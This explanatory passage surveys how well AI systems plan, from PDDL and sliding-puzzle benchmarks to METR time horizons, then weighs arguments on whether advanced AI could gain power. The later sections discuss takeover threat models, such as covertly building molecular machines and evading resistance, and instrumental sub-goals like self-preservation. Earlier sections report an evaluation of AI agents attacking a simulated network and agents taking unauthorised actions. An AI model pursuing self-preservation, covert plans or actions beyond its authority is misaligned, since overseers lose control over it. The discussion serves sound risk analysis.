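The taxi experiments give some support to LeCun's proposal that networks should learn to predict abstract descriptions. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller networks trained on random walks. One learned only to predict the next turn, and the other also learned to predict its own next internal state. The extra task raised the share of streets that a probe could recover from 82 to 95 per cent, but success in the hardest detour test rose only from 77.5 to 78.5 per cent. The choice of training routes affected success in that test far more. The large network trained on noisy shortest paths passed it 0.2 per cent of the time, compared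 with 63 per cent for one of the same size trained on random walks.

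## Testing how well current AI systems plan

A tester can also judge how well a system plans by giving it a problem and checking the plan it returns. The hard part is finding problems that test planning rather than, say, memory of a published solution.

### How a planning test works

Many planning tests use PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which grew out of the notation in STRIPS. A PDDL problem has two parts. The domain lists the possible actions, with their preconditions and effects. The task lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. For the three crates in the loading bay, the domain might include this action:

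```
(:action move-to-floor
   :parameters   (?x ?y)
   :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x))
   :effect       (and (on-floor ?x) (clear ?y) (not (on ?x ?y))))
```

Here `?x` and `?y` stand for any two crates, and `not` marks a fact that the action deletes. The task would give the starting positions and the goal, `(and (on A B) (on B C))`.

The system returns a list of actions, and a program called a validator goes through them in order from the starting state. It checks each action's precondition, then applies the effects. The plan passes only if every precondition holds and the goal is true at the end. If a plan starts by putting A on B, the validator rejects it at the first step, because C is on top of A. Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, because the validator checks at most 12 actions for a 12-step plan, even if the planner had a trillion sequences to choose from.

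The crate puzzle, which researchers call Blocksworld, appears in countless textbooks and web pages, so a language model may have learned how to solve it. Testers therefore often replace the names with meaningless ones:

```
(:action kq7
   :parameters   (?x ?y)
   :precondition (and (zub ?x ?y) (wem ?x))
   :effect       (and (pov ?x) (wem ?y) (not (zub ?x ?y))))
```

Replacing the names in a planning problem with meaningless ones leaves its logic unchanged. A planning program solves the renamed problem just as easily because it never uses the meanings of names. A language model can no longer rely on remembered solutions, but it also loses useful knowledge, such as what it means for one crate to be on another. A lower score therefore shows that the model relied on the names, but not that it had memorized the answers.

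Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, measured this effect by renaming more and more of the facts in Blocksworld problems. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, gave valid plans for 27 of 40 problems with the ordinary names and for 16 of 40 when every fact had a meaningless name. It always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible with the meaningless names.

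### From failing to rivalling planners

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University built PlanBench (2023), a set of planning problems for language models. They found that the models' plans often looked plausible but failed when a validator checked them. In a companion study, GPT-4, the best model they tested, produced valid plans about 12 per cent of the time, and it did worse when they disguised the names of actions and objects in the problems.

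OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did much better. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Valmeekam and colleagues reported that it solved about 98 per cent of small Blocksworld problems, but only 53 per cent when the names were disguised and 24 per cent when there were more blocks. It also recognized only 27 per cent of unsolvable Blocksworld problems as unsolvable.

In 2025, language models caught up with a strong planning program. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared three language models with LAMA, a planner that searches forward from the starting state. LAMA guides its search partly by *landmarks*, facts that must be true at some point in every solution. In the crate puzzle, one landmark is that A has nothing on top of it.

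Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new problems in eight domains, so the models were unlikely to have seen them. Some problems had as many as 477 blocks to stack or 470 lift passengers to deliver. Each model had one attempt at each problem and couldn't use tools. LAMA had 30 minutes per problem on a single processor core. A 2026 revision of the paper, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, added newer models and other planners.

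| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026 revision) | 245 | 231 |
| Best planner (2026 revision) | 234 | 234 |

When names were disguised, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about 6 per cent fewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro also solved only slightly fewer, though it wrote much more reasoning. It even solved seven more Blocksworld problems with disguised names, which suggests that chance can easily produce small differences when each model has only one attempt.

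Language models and classical planners are good at different problems. In the Spanner domain, an agent collects spanners on its way to a gate and uses them to tighten nuts. GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner problems, while LAMA solved 15. One rule, to pick up every spanner on the way, is probably enough to solve them all, so a model that follows it hardly needs to search. In the Rovers domain, where several vehicles divide the work of collecting samples and sending data, LAMA solved 34 problems and GPT-5 solved 14.

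The models also use far more computing power than LAMA, which needs only an ordinary processor. GPT-5's attempts cost about $100 in total, or roughly 14 cents per problem.

### What longer problems still cost

By October 2026 the strongest models could solve every problem in some tests, so testers had to look at how good the solutions were. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) used a 4 × 4 tray of numbered tiles with one empty square. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the empty square, and the goal is to put the tiles in order. Some trays also had up to three blocked squares. The model had to return a complete solution in one response, without tools, and the instructions asked for the shortest one.

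Cheng and Ling calculated the length of each puzzle's shortest solution by adding up how many squares each tile was from its proper place. A move shifts one tile by one square, so it can reduce this total by at most one, and no solution can take fewer moves than the starting total. They used only puzzles that could be solved in exactly that many moves.

In the main test, each model had three attempts at each of 320 puzzles, whose shortest solutions were 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves long.

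| Model | Reached the goal | Made an illegal move | Extra moves when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 0% | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 0% | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 0% | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 1.7% | 28.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 1.8% | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 4.8% | 19.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 3.4% | 19.8 |

Astra found a shortest solution in 27 per cent of its attempts. On harder puzzles that needed 50 or 60 moves, it still always reached the goal, but took an average of 71 more moves than necessary, or about 126 instead of 55. These puzzles all had two or three blocked squares, which may also explain some of the extra moves.

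The wasted moves would make sense if the models placed a few tiles at a time, a reliable method that people often use but that takes more moves. But Cheng and Ling didn't examine how the models found their solutions. Their puzzles are also easier than many others in that the best solution never has to move a tile away from its place, whereas a harder puzzle may require moves that seem to lead backwards.

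Most of the weaker models' failures were legal sequences of actions that didn't reach the goal. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They gave smaller open models, with up to 27 billion parameters, 1,040 questions of eight kinds about planning problems. A statistical analysis suggested that the answers depended on two separate abilities. One is judging whether an action is possible now and what state it would lead to. The other is judging whether a state can be reached at all and which facts are landmarks.

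In the statistical model that fitted best, the chance of a correct answer is the product of two probabilities, one for each ability. An AI model with a 95 per cent chance on the first and 30 per cent on the second would answer correctly 28.5 per cent of the time. Perfecting the first would raise this only to 30 per cent, while doubling the second would raise it to 57 per cent. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely changed the second. This could explain why a model makes legal moves but still misses the goal, although the strongest models in the sliding-puzzle test seem to have overcome the problem, at least for those puzzles.

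The number of steps alone is a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-oss on a very simple version of Sokoban, in which a player pushes one box along a straight corridor to a goal at the other end. All three models did worse once the solution took more than about 25 moves, even though every move was in the same direction.

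These corridors required no search. Monti and colleagues suggest that the models miscounted the squares, which becomes more likely in longer corridors. Yet the 2025 models in Corrêa's test produced several valid plans of more than 500 steps. PDDL gives every object a name, which may help a model keep track of its place, whereas the squares of a corridor all look the same.

### Should a model propose and a verifier check?

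Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in a position paper that language models can't plan but can help other programs plan. Like LeCun, they doubted that a model could search reliably while using about the same amount of computation on each word. They also doubted that it could check its own plans. They proposed LLM-Modulo, a system in which the model suggests a plan, a separate verifier checks it for errors, and the model tries again if there are any. Any plan that passes is correct, as long as the verifier's description of the world is accurate.

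Evidence now indicates that some language models can plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solves about as many problems as the best planner, and Astra completed every sliding puzzle.

The case for a verifier is still strong, because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on nearly a third of the problems with ordinary names, and without a check its user wouldn't know which plans to trust. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models made their own plans worse by criticizing them, while reliable outside verifiers improved the plans.

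In *GAVEL* (2026), a program detected errors in small models' plans and reported them to the model. This feedback raised success on long tasks from 21.8 to 55.4 per cent for Qwen3-4B and from 41.2 to 76.4 per cent for Qwen3-8B, though the models couldn't always fix the reported errors. In another version, the program repaired the plans itself. Success was then 67.7 per cent with the smaller model and 76.2 per cent with the larger one, so automatic repair was clearly better than feedback only for the smaller model.

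A language model can also leave the search entirely to a planner by translating the request into PDDL for the planner to solve. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added a loop in which the model corrects the PDDL when the planner or validator reports a problem. The table shows success rates on four sets of PlanBench problems.

| Problems | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
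|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Logistics | 49% | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 33% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Disguised logistics | 7% | 100% | 98% | 97% |

The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results but did not help Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 averaged only 28 per cent on these problems without the planner, which is odd because the smaller GPT-5 mini averaged 77 per cent. The amount of reasoning each model did before answering may explain this. If so, GPT-5.4's low scores are a poor measure of its best performance. A language model judged the answers by comparing them with reference plans, which is less reliable than checking them with a validator.

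Other results for disguised Blocksworld vary just as much. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that, without a planner, GPT-5.2 solved 6.2 per cent of 600 problems, Claude 4.6 solved 60.5 per cent and GLM-5 solved 82.0 per cent. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 solved none. The small model Llama 3.1-8B scored 87.3 per cent after the researchers trained it to write PDDL and gave it a planner.

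The planner success rate, as Jiang and colleagues define it, counts the readable translations for which the planner finds a plan, even if the translation has changed the task. A plan that counts as a success may therefore solve the wrong problem. In another of their examples, the translation makes the task impossible by leaving out the fact that a road joins two places, but the planner's failure at least shows that something is missing.

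Giving the models a planner helped less in the Sokoban corridors, where Monti and colleagues found only modest gains. To use the planner, a model first has to describe the corridor in PDDL, and if it miscounts the squares, the planner will solve a corridor of the wrong length.

If a planning problem has no solution, a verifier will reject every plan a model suggests, but it can't indicate when the model should stop looking. Some planners can prove that a problem has no solution, at least when it is small enough to search completely. Language models rarely recognize unsolvable problems. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, four models, including the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, did so less than 10 per cent of the time.

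### Writing a plan and carrying it out

The same researchers compared writing a complete plan with acting one step at a time. They used 50 tasks, ten of them unsolvable. Each task was described in ordinary language, and a hidden PDDL model checked every action. An agent acting step by step could look up the rules, inspect the current state or take an action. The attempt ended if the agent tried an impossible action.

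Acting should have been at least as easy as writing a plan, because an agent could read the task description, work out the whole plan and then carry it out. It also had enough turns to check its progress. For a task that needed ten actions, it had 30 turns, and it could read the description, inspect the state before every action, act and declare the task finished in 25.

The agents did much worse when they acted than when they wrote a plan. The best combination of model and method solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks by writing a plan, but no agent solved more than 40 per cent by acting. Agents mostly acted without inspecting the state, and most failed attempts ended with an impossible action.

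More elaborate methods, such as having the model criticize its own plan or explore several lines of reasoning, used 5 to 22 times as much text as simply asking for a plan, but didn't clearly succeed more often. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method.

An agent may write a good plan and then not follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) had agents state what kind of plan they would use, such as a fixed sequence or a search, before starting. On three sets of tasks, a standard type of agent kept to the structure of its plan in only 22 to 45 per cent of runs, and longer plans were especially hard to follow. Using separate programs to enforce each structure avoided this problem, but the models still didn't reliably choose the best kind of plan for the task.

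### Long tasks in realistic settings

A PDDL problem lists every action the system can take and what each one does, but real work rarely comes with such a list. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, uses practical tasks, mostly in software, and measures their length by how long they take a skilled person.

METR runs each model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon* is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three and a half hours for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

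A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. The model itself may finish much sooner, and it needn't plan the whole task in advance, because it can look at the results of each step before choosing the next. It may also be unreliable on shorter tasks. If the chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every hour of human work, the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about four hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about ten minutes.

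METR says that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, and it gives only a lower limit of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, its success rate would fall to 50 per cent only on tasks longer than those tested. New tasks of that length are expensive because someone has to design each one and skilled people have to spend days doing it. Having few long tasks also makes the estimates less certain. If a model solves 10 of 20, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent.

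In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested how many steps of an attack AI models could complete on a simulated company network. The full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. With a limit of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. The models got further with higher limits, and the best run reached step 22.

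In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. If every step were equally hard and failures were independent, that would imply that the agent succeeded at each step about 96 per cent of the time, counting any retries. The simulated network had no defenders to notice the attack and respond, so the agent could make mistakes that would have ended a real attack.

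Running a business tests whether an agent can manage its affairs for months. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a language model manages a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. Each decision is easy, but a run can involve more than 20 million tokens.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Models forgot orders or assumed deliveries had arrived when they hadn't, and rarely recovered. In one run, a model believed it had closed the business and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. The failures didn't clearly coincide with the model's memory for recent text filling up, so that doesn't seem to explain them.

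Later models have done better. In *Vending-Bench 2*, which lasts for a simulated year, Claude Opus 4.6 ended with about $8,000 on average. Andon Labs, which runs the test, estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. So a model may stay organized all year and still fall far short of a good strategy.

### Finding out why a plan failed

A low score on a planning test could mean that an agent didn't know enough about what its actions cause, didn't find a good sequence of actions, or didn't carry one out. A tester can tell these causes apart by supplying one of the missing pieces and running the test again.

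| What the tester supplies | If success rises sharply, the agent probably lacked |
|---|---|
| A correct description of what each action does | Knowledge |
| A planner that searches for the agent | Search |
| A program that carries out the agent's plan | Execution |

GPT-5.4's results improved sharply when a planner did the search instead. The model had evidently represented the problems well enough to describe them, so its weakness at those settings was search. A planner helped only a little in the Sokoban corridors, which suggests that the problem there was how the models represented the corridor. Tests of execution alone, such as adding up numbers from a dictionary, supply both the knowledge and the plan, so a failure can't be blamed on a lack of either.

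PDDL tests expose weak search well, but they reveal little about whether an agent could have learned the rules for itself. In METR's tasks, the network exercise and the vending simulation, the agent also needs that knowledge of the rules. The overall scores don't separate this knowledge from search and execution, so a tester has to read the records of failed runs or change the test. In the vending simulation, for example, a tester could show the agent an accurate list of outstanding orders every morning. If the disasters stopped, the agent had mainly been losing track of its orders. If they stopped but profits stayed low, the tester would next examine how the agent chose its stock and prices.

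## Judging claims about what an advanced AI could plan

Nobody can test how well an AI plans before it exists, so people who disagree about what a future AI could do have to argue from what planning has achieved so far and from the limits that any planner faces. Some expect an AI that plans much better than people to gain enormous power. Others expect a lack of knowledge to stop it long before that, because it can learn much of what it needs only by trying things out.

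### The case that planning brings power

Arbital argues that people are dangerous because they can imagine a future and work out how to get there, and that most of an advanced AI's impact would come from the same ability. An agent that plans across many fields can use success in one to make up for weakness in another. If it can't make a part, for example, it may be able to earn money and pay someone else to make it.

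Outsiders may not foresee such a plan. Someone who faces a much stronger chess player can be fairly sure of losing without being able to predict the opponent's next move. Similarly, if nobody can think of a way for an AI to reach some goal, that is only weak evidence that no way exists. Arbital adds that when people block one route, the planner often switches to a very similar route that they left open.

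Carlsmith cites Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and a giant open-pit mine as examples of what people have done by planning, learning and cooperating. He doubts that the human brain is close to any limit on these abilities. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's clock ticks about two billion times a second. Clock ticks aren't equivalent to thoughts, so we can't infer from these rates how much faster a machine would plan, but the gap does suggest room for improvement.

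Some writers compare people facing advanced AI with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but not conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Also, a person with no education or tools might do worse in the wild than a chimpanzee would. People owe much of their power to language, culture and the technology they inherit. An AI could use that technology too, and many AIs could work together.

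In Carlsmith's argument, a dangerous AI must be able to plan, understand power, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Much of the dispute is about whether better planning would lead to such performance, and how quickly.

### Why different goals share sub-goals

A driver going to the clinic and a driver going to the beach both need fuel, a working van and an accurate map. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the general idea the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some sub-goals make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

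Staying in existence is useful for many goals, because an agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal. Keeping the same final goal is also useful, because an agent whose goal changes will stop pursuing the old one. Carlsmith's list, which draws on later work by Bostrom, also includes better thinking, better technology and more resources. An agent can pursue all of these without having an urge for power. Bostrom remarks that filing a tax return is useful for many human goals, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

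Keeping options open helps with many goals. Suppose one road leads to a single town and another leads to three, and the agent's goal is equally likely to favour any of the four towns. The second road is the right choice for three goals out of four. Or suppose each option has a random value between 0 and 1 and the agent takes the best. On average, it gets 0.5 with one option, 0.8 with four and 0.9 with nine.

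The same numbers show why an agent might not seek as much power as it can. Going from four options to nine adds only 0.1, so it isn't worthwhile if the agent loses more than that in getting the extra options. People who notice an AI gathering resources may cause such a loss by resisting. An agent with a modest goal may therefore have little reason to keep gathering resources, unless more resources always advance its goal.

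OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment gives a small example of a shared sub-goal. Two teams of AI players learned the game in a simulated world with blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to climb over with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away beforehand. Both teams competed for objects that earned no reward in themselves. Carlsmith cautions that it isn't clear how much planning the players did.

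The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis on an agent with randomly chosen desires. He found that such an agent would tend to preserve its desires and to prefer options that leave it more choices later, but he found no such tendency towards the other sub-goals on Bostrom's list. One objection is that his models included no action comparable to gathering resources, so they could hardly have shown a preference for it.

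Training could also stop an AI from considering some plans. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and wrongly wants to send power only to town A. Hacking into more computers might help it do this, but it may have been trained never to consider such plans. He thinks this is possible but may be hard, because the system would have to ignore plans that its own model predicts would work.

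### When thinking can't replace an experiment

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks chess has misled people about AI. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, from late 2023, he recalls a chess program that he and two other students wrote in 2001. It listed every sequence of four moves, scored the final positions by counting pieces, and worked backwards to the best first move. It beat their professor. A program like this can improve just by looking further ahead, because it can work out from the rules exactly what each move will do.

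Lee argues that most important tasks have no such rules. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials while looking for a good light-bulb filament. Companies build a rough version of a product to find out whether anyone wants it. Such experiments take time and usually need other people's help. Reading more doesn't solve the problem. If a physics student reaches the limits of human knowledge after 20 textbooks, another 180 won't take her much further.

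Lee infers from this that AI will level off near human performance on many tasks. That inference fails in games such as Go, where MuZero and its predecessors went beyond what people knew by playing against themselves. They used computing time to gain new knowledge. An AI may be able to do the same wherever a computer can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics and programming. Lee's argument is much stronger when nobody has an accurate simulator and the agent has to wait to see what happens in the world.

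Lee also draws on a 1945 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners would fail because the knowledge they needed was scattered among millions of people. Lee expects rocket companies to have the best AI for designing rockets, and he doubts that weapons makers would share what they know with a rogue AI. But companies that use AI do give it access to their private knowledge. If thousands of companies use copies of the same model, how much any one copy can learn will depend on whether the copies can share information.

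Bostrom once imagined an AI that designs a way to build tiny machines from individual molecules, then secretly fills the world with them. Lee objects that this would take years of trial and error with expensive equipment. In an interview with Lee, Bostrom replied that a smarter designer could choose, from a huge range of designs, one that tolerates uncertainty. Lego bricks, for example, click into place without anyone measuring them.

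Suppose a part works only if some property of a material falls within a certain range. The designer's best estimate of the property is 5, with a standard deviation of 1. A delicate design that needs a value between 4.9 and 5.1 has an 8 per cent chance of working. A tolerant design that accepts anything between 3 and 8 has a 98 per cent chance, and the designer can choose it without doing an experiment.

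But the designer has to know how uncertain the estimate is. If the true standard deviation is 3, the chance that the tolerant design works falls to 59 per cent. The risk also grows with the number of parts. With 20 independent parts, each with a 97.6 per cent chance of working, the whole machine works 61 per cent of the time. At 59 per cent each, it almost never works. Searching through millions of designs for the one that looks most tolerant increases the risk further, because the search tends to find designs whose tolerance the model overestimates.

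Bostrom's reply is therefore strongest in fields where people have already measured how things vary. Engineers can build a bridge without testing a full-size copy because they know from long experience with steel and concrete how large a safety margin to leave, but nobody has comparable experience with molecular factories.

### What follows from needing experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that thought alone is sometimes not enough. Good prediction can require experiments, and experiments require steering, so they conclude in *If Anyone Builds It* that nobody can make a superintelligent AI safe by building one that only predicts.

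Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of their book, disputes this. According to the review, the need for experiments shows only that a system predicts some things less well if it can't act. A weather model that could run experiments would be more accurate, but it wouldn't control the weather. If an AI ran experiments, markets, societies and ecosystems would also respond to what it did and limit its power.

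The review is right that a system can predict without pursuing goals, as long as its users accept less accurate predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares are describing a system that isn't held to that limit on accuracy. The two claims could both be true because they are about different kinds of system, such as a weather model that people use for its limited forecasts and one that they train to improve its forecasts by any means available.

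The review is less convincing when it says that language models cannot act in the world and that ordinary, interpretable programs do the planning for AI agents. Companies now train language models to choose actions, and AI agents have taken unauthorised multi-step actions on real computer systems.

The need for experiments makes a secret plan harder, because experiments take time and may require equipment, money or help that other people can refuse. It doesn't make one impossible, because some experiments are quick and look like ordinary work. The protection depends on which experiments the plan needs.

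### Chaos and long-term strategy

Jeffrey Heninger, who analysed the pinball machine, studied chaos with Aysja Johnson at AI Impacts. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) considers what chaos means for advanced AI by comparing three games. Most adults already play noughts and crosses perfectly. In chess, computers have shown that people were far from perfect. In pinball, neither a person nor an AI can plan several bounces ahead, so more intelligence hardly helps with that part of the game.

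The article uses this to dismiss stories in which an AI says something to one person, who then speaks slightly differently to the next, and so on until someone builds a dangerous factory. Small unknown differences would grow along the chain until the AI could no longer predict the result. The same may be true inside a single brain. Chaotic neural activity typically becomes unpredictable in less than a second, so even an extremely accurate copy of a brain might soon behave differently from the original.

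People face these limits too, yet they have built cities and sent spacecraft to other planets. The argument from chaos shows that an AI couldn't do much better than people only if people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns that matter. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them.

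An agent can also control some systems that it can't predict. A double pendulum swings chaotically when left alone, but shaking its pivot fast enough can hold it upright. AI Impacts notes that people can influence the weather somewhat by seeding clouds, although controlling it would require daily adjustments as new uncertainties grew. Such control needs less foresight, but the agent has to keep observing the system and acting on it, which gives people more chances to notice the agent or cut off its access.

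In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expect AI to be far better than people at work that someone can judge soon after it is finished, such as a program or a bridge design. They expect a much smaller advantage in strategic work, such as running a company or a country, because beyond some point the future is so uncertain that a sophisticated model predicts no better than a simple rule.

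Some writers think a firm run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers could compete with a firm run by an AI. If they are right, an AI that tried to take over the world would face people with powerful AI tools of their own, and its skill at strategy might not give it a decisive advantage.

Barak and Edelman argue that if quick reasoning were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers on reasoning tests, roughly three standard deviations above the mean. They cite the test scores that Swedish men received when they entered the army. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and members of parliament about 0.7.

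Another explanation, from AI Impacts, is that leaders also need other qualities, such as charisma, and few people have all of them. The scores also compare only people, so they can't show what would happen far outside the human range. AI Impacts accepts that more intelligence may bring smaller gains when the future is chaotic, but doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligent AI. Finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is itself hard.

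An agent can do better over a long period without seeing further ahead if it revises its plans more often. If the chief executive reviews the firm's strategy every month and the AI reviews it every hour, the AI can respond to bad news much sooner, but it gains little if the news comes only once a month. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore strongest for decisions that a firm can't easily reverse and whose results take years to appear.

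They also expect long-term strategy to be hard to learn by trial and error. If any step can lead to a dead end, an AI rewarded only after a long chain of steps will rarely get a reward to learn from. Rewarding sub-goals along the way helps, but someone has to know which sub-goals lead to long-term success.

### Evidence from forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, think the word "intelligence" confuses the debate because it covers both capability and power. In their view, people are powerful because they use tools, so an AI should be compared with people who use AI rather than people working alone. They predict that AI won't forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people, especially if those people work in teams and use simple software.

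The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is also doubtful. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* describes a competition he cites, in which 160 teams used detailed records of families to predict how the families' lives would turn out. The best results were only slightly better than simple guessing. Sunstein, like Hayek, thinks many social outcomes depend on more facts than anyone could collect. He accepts that AI may sometimes forecast better than people, and that with rich enough data it could give an accurate range of probabilities for some outcomes.

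The family competition took place before today's language models, and better forecasting systems have appeared since. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. It grades them by *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

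In October 2025, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model 0.101, adjusted for question difficulty (lower is better). The institute projected from the trend that the models would match the superforecasters in about late 2026, so that comparison may already be out of date. In the summer of 2025, an AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, ahead of most of the human entrants.

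AI matching the best human forecasters would not settle the dispute. If AI scores then stopped improving, that would suggest that people were already near the limit of accuracy on such questions. If the scores kept improving well beyond those of humans, even humans using AI tools, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would look wrong.

Most questions in forecasting tournaments are about what will happen, but a planner has to predict what would happen if it took a particular action. A system can predict floods from a barometer without knowing that moving the needle won't change the river. Forecasting scores are therefore better evidence of an AI's general knowledge of the world than of its ability to change events.

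Feedback also matters for developing expertise. Sotala cites research by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants become genuine experts, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts generally don't. Weather forecasters face the same kind of question every day and soon learn whether they were right. An AI may learn faster from each result than a person would, but it still has to wait for the results.

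### How to check a claim

General arguments about intelligence or chaos can't settle whether an AI could carry out a particular plan. A more useful approach is to write down the plan's causal steps, from what the AI can do now to the final result, and ask five questions about each one:

1. What does the agent have to know for this step to work?
2. Can it find that out by thinking, from existing data, or only from a new experiment?
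3. How long will that take?
4. Who might resist or refuse to help?
5. If the step fails, can the agent recover and try again?

A claim often sounds plausible because it leaves out steps. "The AI designs a machine and builds it" leaves out buying materials, making the parts, testing them and finding out why the first version failed. A claim that an AI could never do something may depend on an unstated assumption, for example that it would have to work alone or that nobody would sell it what it needs.

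Checking the steps of a listed plan tests only that plan. If one step is impossible, the plan fails, but a better planner may find another way to the same goal. The most convincing objection therefore applies to every possible plan. To find one, critics can look for landmarks, which are conditions that every plan for a goal must meet at some point. The planner LAMA uses them to guide its search. If every plan for a goal includes a slow experiment, planning the other steps better won't avoid the wait.

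The steps of a plan may succeed or fail together, so multiplying a separate probability for each step can give the wrong answer. In his argument about catastrophe, Carlsmith estimates the probability of each of six premises assuming the earlier ones are true, which is the right way to multiply when premises are connected. His overall estimate was about 5 per cent in 2021, and he raised it to over 10 per cent a year later, so even a careful calculation depends heavily on judgement.

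### Developing a new medicine

Suppose someone claims that an advanced AI could develop a new medicine for a lung disease in a month. The table applies the five questions to this claim, using round figures for the times.

| Step | What the agent must know | Where the knowledge comes from | Time | Who could stop it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target in the body | What causes the disease | Existing data and laboratory experiments | 2 years | Few people | Choose another |
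| Design a molecule | What will act on the target | Mostly thought and computation, with laboratory checks | 2 years | Few people | Design another |
| Test it in cells and animals | Whether it works and is toxic | New experiments | 1 year | Laboratories, ethics committees | Go back to the design |
| Test its safety in people | What dose people tolerate | New experiments | 1 year | Regulators, volunteers | Volunteers may suffer lasting harm |
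| Test whether it helps patients | Whether they do better with it | New experiments | 5 years | Regulators, hospitals, patients | Years of work are lost |
| Get approval and manufacture it | Whether the evidence and factory meet the rules | Trial results and inspections | 1 year | Regulators, suppliers | Sometimes repairable |

The whole process takes 12 years. If an AI did the first two steps instantly, the rest would still take eight years, so the project would be only one and a half times as fast. The claim about developing a medicine in a month is therefore wrong, although an AI might well design a promising molecule in that time.

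The trials are slow because they supply knowledge that nobody has yet. Suppose a medicine harms one patient in 1,000. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, researchers need to give it to about 3,000 people. If the harm appears only after two years, they also have to wait two years. An accurate simulation of the human body might replace some of this work, but researchers would first need experiments to build and validate it.

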